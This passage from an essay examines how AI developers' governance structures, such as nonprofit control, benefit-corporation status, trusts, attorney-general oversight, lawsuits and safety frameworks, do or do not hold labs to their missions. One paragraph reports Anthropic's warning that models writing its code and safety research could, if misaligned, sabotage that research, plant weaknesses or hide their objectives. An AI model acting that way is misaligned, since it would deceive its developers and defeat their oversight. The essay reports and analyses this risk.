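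Google never granted the independence DeepMind wanted, so these accounts, which rely partly on unnamed sources, do not show a safeguard failing in a crisis. They do suggest that founders should settle who has control before they take the money. OpenAI's investors in 2019 and Anthropic's in 2021 agreed to unusual terms when they bought their stakes, but Google already owned DeepMind and had little to gain by giving up control. DeepMind's researchers could presumably have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's did, but there is no sign that they organised to do so.

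### xAI gives up its public-benefit status

xAI, Musk's AI company, began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a form similar to a Delaware PBC. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law also required a yearly assessment by an outsider and a public report on the company's impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

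The company dropped this status in May 2024, less than two years after it began and while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. xAI did not announce the change, which became widely known only after CNBC found it in state records (MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*). xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

Nobody has shown that commercial pressure caused the change. Musk may have decided that the yearly assessment was not worth the trouble. Either way, benefit status offers little protection on its own. It allowed xAI's directors to consider the public but gave no outsider the power to keep that duty in place. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust would make it harder for those companies to drop their missions, though a supermajority may be able to override the trust.

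### A long record from Denmark

AI companies have used these structures for only a few years, but Denmark has a much longer record with industrial foundations, which are nonprofits that own a business and usually exist mainly to preserve it. The best-known examples control Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Some economists expected foundation-owned companies to perform badly, because a foundation's board chooses its own successors and no owner stands to gain personally by making managers work harder.

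In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) tested whether foundation-owned companies behave differently from others. They used Denmark's official register of foundations to find 394 such companies, leaving out financial companies and very small businesses. They tracked these companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish firms.

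| Measure | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Firms alive at age 30 that were gone by age 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Share of assets paid for with owners' capital instead of debt | 52% | 42% |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The foundation-owned firms were much larger, which could explain some of these differences, so Thomsen and colleagues adjusted most of their comparisons for size, industry and profitability, and ran separate comparisons with large firms and with family firms. The foundation-owned firms still had more stable owners and less debt. They were less likely than other large firms to close or merge, but the difference from family firms was too small to be reliable.

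Another problem is that the 40-year survival figures overstate the advantage of foundation ownership. A founder typically gives a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, often around 30 years after starting it, so businesses that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Comparing survival between ages 30 and 60 is fairer, and the gap is still very large. But founders may also choose this form for companies that were already stable. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that foundation ownership caused the longer lives.

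Foundation boards seem willing to hold managers accountable for poor results. In ordinary years, fewer managers left foundation-owned firms than comparable firms. After a year of losses, that difference disappeared, and managers were more likely to leave foundation-owned firms than family firms. The data do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, but the pattern suggests that a nonprofit owner can replace executives without ruining the business, at least when the reason is poor results.

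The 2018 study did not examine financial performance, but earlier research, some of it by Thomsen, found that foundation-owned companies were on average about as profitable as others or slightly more so, and did no worse in growth or stock-market returns. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a newer comparison across 28 countries, in which foundation-owned firms scored about 8 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings while remaining financially competitive. These ratings are the closest thing in this research to a measure of responsible conduct, but they are weak evidence of whether a company would delay its most valuable product because of a small risk of disaster. Foundations that own companies also fund some of this research. The Carlsberg Foundation, for instance, has funded the international project *Long-Term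 Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*.

### From breweries to frontier developers

The Danish evidence is a good answer to the objection that companies under nonprofit control will be inefficient because they lack profit-seeking owners. It also shows that a foundation can stay in control of a large business for decades. But it is much less reassuring about a company that needs enormous amounts of outside capital.

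Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits firms that can fund much of their growth from their own cash flow. A company that earns 20% a year on its capital and reinvests everything will have about 1.7 times as much capital after three years. If the cost of training a leading AI model keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it will be about 43 times as high by then. Fast-growing sales could cover that gap for a while, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also had to raise money repeatedly from investors. Among firms with at least 100 employees, the Danish foundation-owned companies scored lower than others on long-term investment, which weakens the case for relying on a foundation to finance data centres.

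A brewery's suppliers and staff also have less power over it than an AI lab's do. If Carlsberg's foundation dismissed the chief executive, a few hundred brewers could not rebuild the company at a competitor within a week. OpenAI's researchers might have come close to doing that at Microsoft.

The Danish foundations also have a different purpose. A foundation whose main duty is to preserve its company would have had strong reason to take Altman back as soon as the staff threatened to leave. A nonprofit meant to protect humanity has to be able to accept serious damage to its company. The Danish research measures success partly by how long companies survive, so it can't show whether such a nonprofit would go through with a decision that might end the business.

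## Who can enforce the mission?

If directors put the company's survival ahead of its mission, someone else has to hold them to their duty. Members of the public generally can't, because courts only hear cases from people with standing, a recognised legal stake in the dispute. OpenAI promises to benefit all of humanity, but that promise alone doesn't give a person standing. State attorneys general, donors, shareholders and employees can each do something, but their powers and motives differ greatly.

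### What an attorney general has to prove

A charity has no owners to object when its directors misuse its assets, so American states make their attorneys general responsible for acting against such misuse. The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI cites a state law that also covers out-of-state charities if they do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit based in San Francisco, so it answers to the attorneys general of both states.

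An attorney general can investigate a charity, object to a transaction and sue. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) noted that California law also lets the attorney general ask a judge to remove a charity's director, and cited two cases that the state had brought against veterans' charities. A fellow director can make the same request. If that law applies to a Delaware nonprofit, Paul Christiano could ask a judge to remove another director even if the rest of the board outvoted him.

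To win, the state would have to show that directors broke their duty to the charity's purpose, which is much harder than showing that they made a bad decision. If OpenAI's safety committee read the test results, asked sensible questions and wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the state would probably lose. It would have a strong case if emails showed that the members thought the model was dangerous and released it anyway to protect a share sale. But few directors would put that in writing, and the state would need a reason to investigate before it could find such emails.

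### How OpenAI's 2024 plan failed

The officials could act much more easily in 2024 because OpenAI openly proposed to change its structure. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review on 9 October, after news of the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with California Attorney General Rob Bonta.

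Under the plan OpenAI (2024) published on 27 December, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that the company's success would leave the nonprofit better funded and better able to pursue the mission. But the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, worried that a rich nonprofit would make it easier for the company to turn into a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

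Some critics focused on the price. Buyers usually pay extra for control of a company. The Markup (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen estimated this premium alone at $30 billion or more for OpenAI. That January, press reports put the nonprofit's whole proposed stake at about $30 billion. If both figures were right, the nonprofit would have received nothing for its existing claim on profits.

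In April 2025 more than 30 people wrote to both attorneys general. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and, as Fortune reported, nine former OpenAI employees. Their letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), argued that no price would be high enough for the nonprofit to give up control of OpenAI. The nonprofit exists to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and the signatories thought controlling a leading developer would serve that purpose better than any amount of money. They also asked why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles a year later.

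The letter also argued that the attorneys general, who supervise charities, could oversee OpenAI's technology only as long as a charity controlled it. The group asked them to demand an explanation from OpenAI and to stop any restructuring that ended the nonprofit's control.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The open letter may have strengthened their position, but Jennings had already been reviewing the plan for six months when the letter appeared.

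OpenAI's new plan still removed the caps on investors' profits. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions". The two officials kept negotiating until October. They also used the review to raise concerns about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, warning the company in September after meeting its lawyers, according to AP's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). In California's final agreement, OpenAI promises to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

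Bonta and Jennings won these changes without suing, probably because a long delay would have put OpenAI's funding at risk. The open letter cited reports that some recent investments depended on removing the profit caps. A lawsuit could have held up that money even if the state eventually lost. The officials gave up most of this leverage when they agreed not to object, and they may not get it back unless OpenAI wants to restructure again.

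### What the critics did not get

The Not For Private Gain coalition counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and called the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, but it considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The table compares critics' demands with what the officials obtained. The last demand came from Eyes On OpenAI, a separate coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits.

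| What critics wanted | What the attorneys general obtained |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit in every decision | It comes first only on safety and security |
| The nonprofit keeps control of the company's management | It appoints the directors and can halt unsafe releases |
| The nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | No such right, and Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI |
| Profits above the caps go to the nonprofit | A 26% stake and a warrant |
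| OpenAI keeps its promise to help a careful rival that is close to AGI | The promise is among the company's published principles, but not in its certificate of incorporation |
| OpenAI's assets move to an independent nonprofit | No transfer |

Eyes On OpenAI's demand had a precedent in Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit. It moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and ended up giving more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). A similar transfer by OpenAI would have produced a charity with no reason to please OpenAI's managers. But if the charity had received only money, it would have had no say over how OpenAI built AGI, which was the open letter's main concern.

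Weissman was harsher about the final deal. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The board did try in 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but he is right that changing legal documents cannot make directors use their powers.

The memorandum makes some lapses easier to prove. If the company failed to publish its annual report on the mission, California would only have to show that the report was missing, not that directors had been disloyal. If officials decided that appointing Christiano did not satisfy the clause about a second separate director, they could go to San Francisco's Superior Court, which hears disputes under the agreement. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and California could reopen the whole matter if OpenAI had given it false information. Other promises, such as having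 "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, would be much harder to enforce.

Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". California's officials have more mixed incentives. The first promise in their agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the introduction mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits. A state that depends on a company's taxes may hesitate to shut down that company's most profitable product.

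None of this supervision extends to Anthropic's board, because no charity controls the company.

### Donors and *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a donor. He gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in February 2024, withdrew the suit in June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

Musk's new suit made 26 claims, three of them on behalf of OpenAI's nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed those three because Musk had no standing to sue for the nonprofit. He could continue only with claims about his own dealings with OpenAI, the most important of which was breach of charitable trust.

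A donor who gives a hospital $1 million normally has no say over how it spends the money. But if she gives it on the condition that the hospital builds a children's ward, and the hospital accepts, it may hold the money in a charitable trust. Spending it on a car park would then breach that trust. Musk had to show that he had attached a similar condition to his gifts in his early communications with Altman and Greg Brockman, that they had broken it, and that he had sued in time.

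OpenAI replied that the gifts came without conditions. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI also denied promising to remain a nonprofit forever. It said that Musk had supported creating a for-profit company, left when his co-founders refused to give him control, and sued only after starting a competitor, xAI.

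Musk's lawyer Steven Molo accepted that a charity can own a business, but compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and begun selling the Picassos. He also had evidence that was awkward for the defence. The Daily Journal reported that Brockman had written in his journal that starting a for-profit and cutting Musk out would be "morally bankrupt". AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Brockman testified his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

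In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion while the case continued, because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. Fortune (2025) reported that she offered an early trial "given the public interest at stake". In January 2026 she rejected OpenAI's attempt to end the case without a trial.

### What Musk asked the court to do

Musk changed his demands three weeks before the trial. Until then, according to OpenAI's filing, he had wanted the nonprofit to pay him personally more than $100 billion. His expert had multiplied the company's value by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of that share the expert attributed to Musk's contributions. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion when it was received, so a lawsuit meant to protect the charity could have transferred more than three-quarters of that amount to one of its donors.

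In April Musk asked for the money to go to the nonprofit instead. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers, and undo the 2025 recapitalisation. Under his proposal, future product releases, fundraising and corporate deals would have had to respect OpenAI's original commitments, and the judge could have punished violations as contempt of court.

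OpenAI objected that this was another claim on the nonprofit's behalf, which Musk had no standing to bring, and that it would push aside the attorneys general who had approved the deal. The objection points to a problem for donors, who may lack standing if they ask for the money to go to the charity, but would take it from the charity if they asked for it back. Gonzalez Rogers let the trial go ahead, and by then Musk was seeking up to $150 billion for the nonprofit.

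### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

A charitable trust claim had to be filed within three years. Musk filed on 5 August 2024, so events before August 2021 were too old unless he had a good reason for not knowing about them. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it created the for-profit company in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was complete, or at least clear to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, but the jury agreed with OpenAI.

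Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI's leaders had breached one. The verdict is therefore not evidence that OpenAI has kept or abandoned its mission, or that Musk would have won if he had sued earlier.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that by 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge had suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Winning the appeal would probably only get Musk another chance to argue the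 merits.

Time limits are a particular problem when an organisation changes gradually. A reasonable donor might have accepted OpenAI's 2019 company because the nonprofit controlled it and the caps limited investors' profits. If the same donor objected only when the caps disappeared in 2025, a court might say that the important change had happened six years earlier. Donors who care about an organisation's structure should put their conditions in a written contract when they make the gift. Canada and Germany are well placed to do this with LawZero because they can also make later payments depend on LawZero meeting the conditions.

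### A $2 million ticket to court

Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to balance profit with the public interest, but only if those suing together own at least 2% of the company's shares. For companies listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the minimum is 24,097 shares, or 0.0002% of the company if it were worth $1 trillion. Four hundred people with $5,000 of shares each could reach the minimum together. Before the listing, they would have needed 2% of the company, or $20 billion at the same valuation.

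OpenAI's shareholders still face the higher requirement of 2% because the company is private. At the $852 billion valuation reported during the trial, a 2% stake was worth about $17 billion, which only Microsoft, the Foundation and perhaps a few others could reach. A stock market listing would reduce the requirement to $2 million.

Winning such a case is much harder than qualifying to bring one, as MPower's shareholders discovered in July 2026. A 2025 summary posted under *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* noted that no Delaware PBC had been held liable for failing to serve its public mission.

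Few shareholders would want to sue for more caution anyway. Suppose an investor with $2 million of Anthropic stock wins a six-month delay of a dangerous model, and the share price falls 5%. She loses $100,000 and perhaps her legal costs, while almost all the benefit goes to other people. The open letter made this argument against OpenAI's first plan, saying that the only people able to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit would have been those with a financial reason to want more profit. MPower's shareholders fit that description.

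Some shareholders might still sue. A diversified investor like James McRitchie, who sued Meta, might accept a small loss on Anthropic to avoid a disaster that would affect everything he owned. A charity worried about AI could also buy $2 million of shares to gain the right to sue. It would keep the shares, so its main costs would be legal fees and the risk that the price fell. Even if the charity lost, its case might force the company to release useful documents, as Musk's did.

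OpenAI's shareholders can remove the company's directors, and this power could also weaken the mission. Not For Private Gain found that removal takes a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 10%, about 74% would be enough. The Foundation would still appoint the replacements, but directors might become more reluctant to annoy investors.

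### What staff can report

Employees know the most about whether a developer follows its own rules, but they have no general right to sue over its mission. They can warn the directors, tell the authorities, speak publicly or resign.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. An employee with $2 million in shares could lose them all by refusing to sign, even if she had no plans to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused anyway. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares under them and would not.

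Such terms also weaken the other enforcers. For example, an attorney general can hardly investigate a misleading safety test if everyone who knows about it has promised to keep quiet.

California's SB 53 now gives better protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

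The law doesn't cover many people who may see evidence of a problem. A sales engineer who saw an alarming test result, for example, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Many actions that might betray a mission are legal, such as closing a safety team or giving most of a company's computing power to products. An employee could still tell the directors or the press about them.

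Former employees have voiced most of the public criticism so far. Nine of them signed the open letter, and Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the company's safety committee needed more independence. The largest action by current staff was the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, which helped defeat the nonprofit board.

Employees can best help enforce the mission by giving information to someone who can act on it. Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI finds that managers deleted the worst test results from a report, both in the published version and in the safety committee's copy. She tells California's attorney general, who could raise the matter with the Foundation's directors. The directors could halt the model's release and replace the company's board. If they knowingly did nothing, the attorney general could sue them for neglecting the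 charity's mission.

If the same thing happened at Anthropic, the attorney general could seek a small fine under SB 53 for a misleading safety report. But the state could not use charity law to make the trustees act. They would have to decide for themselves whether to remove the directors they had chosen.

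## Can a cautious developer hold back while rivals advance?

Trustees who care about humanity might still keep directors who refuse to slow down. If a less careful company is about to release an equally dangerous model, a cautious developer loses customers by delaying and may protect nobody. Anthropic gave much the same reason in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause, whatever its rivals did, if its safeguards fell behind its models. Directors who accept this reasoning can keep pace with rivals and still believe they are following their mission.

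### Why a careful company might want to lead

Amodei argues that a company that builds AI carefully can leave everyone at lower risk than if it did not exist. Part of his argument is about research. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do misbehave in revealing ways, and a company that trains them can examine the training process as well as the finished model.

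That is a good reason to have access to very capable models, but a weaker reason to have the most capable ones. A laboratory one year behind the leaders could still study models that deceive their users.

A leading company can also change what its rivals do, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Safety frameworks are probably the best example. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month a group of companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would write such frameworks. By the end of 2025 twelve developers had one, and California law now requires them. Anthropic deserves some of the credit, but so do the governments that asked for the promises.

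Officials may also pay more attention to a company that builds leading models. After Amodei called in September 2026 for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps. But the same government had already punished Anthropic for refusing its demands. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump announced in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology because Anthropic would not permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld that designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. A small laboratory would have had far fewer government demands to refuse and much less to lose by refusing them.

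### Does another careful company speed everyone up?

Critics reply that every strong new developer makes the others hurry, because it bids for the same chips and researchers, shows competitors what is possible, and takes customers from companies that wait. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The industry's history supports the critics' case. Musk and Altman helped start OpenAI partly because they did not want Google to control general AI alone. Several OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021, hoping to be more careful. Musk later started xAI, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence. Each founder wanted a better alternative to the existing developers, but their new companies made the race much more crowded.

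Events in 2022 support both sides. Anthropic had a working version of Claude that summer and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed a race by a few months at most. But ChatGPT alarmed Google's managers, who rushed out a competitor. One company's release changed how fast the others moved, which suggests that the timing of a leading developer's releases matters a great deal.

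The two sides mainly disagree about how much later dangerous AI would arrive if the careful developer did not exist. Suppose every extra year of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the developer's research and example lower it by two. The developer then makes the world safer only if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than two years. People who think many well-funded rivals would build the same models anyway expect it to bring dangerous AI forward by a few months, while those who think the leaders speed up the rest of the industry expect a much larger effect.

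Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, and the company's effect on that pace may have changed since 2021. Removing one developer should matter less now that more are near the frontier. But Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. A company that leads in automating its own research could therefore speed up progress more than any new entrant has.

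### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

Staying at the frontier can fund safety research only if the developer spends some of what it earns on that research. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

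Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

OpenAI's promise to give its safety team 20% of its computing power was modest, because it applied only to the power the company had secured by mid-2023. If the company's supply grew tenfold, that 20% would become 2% of the total. OpenAI also gave outsiders no way to check whether the team was receiving its share. The nonprofit legally controlled the company throughout, but there is no public sign that its board tried to enforce the promise. OpenAI could have kept the promise without delaying a model, by giving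 its safety researchers chips that other teams wanted.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's promise was more demanding. Its first framework defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of precautions that became stricter as models became more dangerous. In text quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said the system "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary precautions.

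The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but made several rules more flexible. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six and replaced some fixed tests with broader arguments about risk. It said the three-month schedule had forced staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

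In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that its main concerns at that level did not depend much on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. This is plausible, but Anthropic made the change about a week before releasing its first model under that standard.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version had tied each level of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. According to Fortune (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic alone to stop training while competitors continued.

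Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others trained and released models with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own.

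Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on what its competitors do. Most of it applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it has a significant lead |
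| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily to delay |
| At least one close competitor is careless | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

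The last situation worries most people, and it is where Anthropic has kept the most freedom. Even a clear lead would provide only limited time. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed seven months to finish its safeguards, it could resume after about four months, when its rivals caught up. It would also rarely have "clear evidence" about a competitor's unfinished models.

The new policy has some advantages. Anthropic must publish regular Risk Reports, and independent experts must review those on highly capable models. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. But if their case for accepting the risks relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create the danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve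 the report. The trustees therefore vote directly on the excuse that would most tempt a company racing its rivals.

That vote is less secure than their power to elect directors, because the board only has to consult them before changing the policy. Outside shareholders could do little if the trustees approved a bad report. According to Sharma, the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with its October prospectus, lets shareholders enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year.

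Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might loosen the rules if competitors ignored similar ones. It is more honest about this in the 2026 version. But a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic gave up its promise before a careless rival had forced it to choose between pausing and competing.

### The limited release of Mythos

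In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, was too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access to around forty companies instead, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Criminals could have used the model to break into computer systems, and the limited release gave defenders time to fix some of the flaws.

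Anthropic showed real restraint by withholding a model it could have sold to millions of customers, without a court or regulator ordering it to. But it had little reason to fear that a competitor would immediately sell an equivalent model, and it kept developing stronger ones. The decision therefore shows that a leading company can give up some sales, but not that it would let a rival overtake it.

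The restriction also failed to keep out an unauthorised group, which reached Mythos on the day of the announcement through a contractor's access to an outside supplier's systems. A developer that keeps a dangerous model from the public still has to protect it from theft, and every partner with access makes that harder.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Anthropic's prospectus describes another delay, in which the company postponed the main training run of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). The company warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue growth.

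Anthropic does not plan to slow frontier AI development by itself, though a month's delay is meaningful in this industry. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's prospectus that it will admit outside evaluators without waiting for other developers to do the same, but that the rest of its plan for slower development requires the whole industry. He also found that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

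Nolan's account of the risk section suggests a problem with that plan. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research. If those models were misaligned, they could undermine the research or introduce weaknesses into later models. The company also warned that as its models get better at hiding their objectives, it may get worse at measuring how aligned they are. By its own account, Anthropic thinks it needs a method of development that could make danger harder for it to notice.

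Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards test their commitment to safety by calculating what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could afford such a delay. Its contractual obligations of $70.7 billion a year come to about $17 billion over 90 days. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the November share sales, which raised roughly $117 billion more. The company would also keep selling its existing models during the delay.

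Anthropic's contracts leave plenty of room for a short delay but very little for a pause of several years. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. That is about 12 years of revenue at the rate of its third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion, so it can pay only if its sales keep growing quickly.

### Scoring the developers' frameworks

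If a nonprofit or an independent trust makes a developer more cautious, the developer's written commitments should be stronger than those of ordinary companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check. In December 2025, a team from the French nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each developer on each criterion, the paper gives a score, quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and suggestions for improvement.

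Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
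| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore triple the median score without inventing anything. Governance has the largest gap, probably because other industries offer many examples to copy. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks got no points for internal audits, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of a dedicated risk executive.

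The low scores weaken the claim that good practice spreads through imitation. Other companies copied Anthropic's idea of publishing a framework, but most left out much of what would make one useful. For example, they wrote that they "may consider" a pause, but didn't specify who would decide. Several also measured their risks against their competitors' risks. Stelling and colleagues warned that this could lead companies to collectively weaken their standards, and two months later Anthropic made its main promises to delay depend on competitors.

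Scores do seem to follow organisational form to some extent. In an earlier round of ratings in July 2025, SaferAI scored the two companies with unusual structures, Anthropic (35%) and OpenAI (33%), clearly above the three without them, Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). But people who worried about AI founded both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies started writing frameworks early, so the same beliefs could explain their structures and their scores. Five companies are too few to separate these explanations.

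Organizational form also can't explain most of the gaps in these frameworks. Even the best one earned only about a third of the available points, and nothing prevents an ordinary company from appointing a risk officer or hiring auditors. The scores measure what companies wrote down, not whether they followed it. California law may even encourage vague frameworks, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a developer that promises less is less likely to break it.

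### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Companies could escape the problem by agreeing not to race. OpenAI made an early offer of this kind in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and assist it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

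It makes sense for the weaker of two rival laboratories to join the stronger one in the last months before AGI, when cutting corners could be most dangerous. The combined project would have room to slow down, and it would have more safety researchers.

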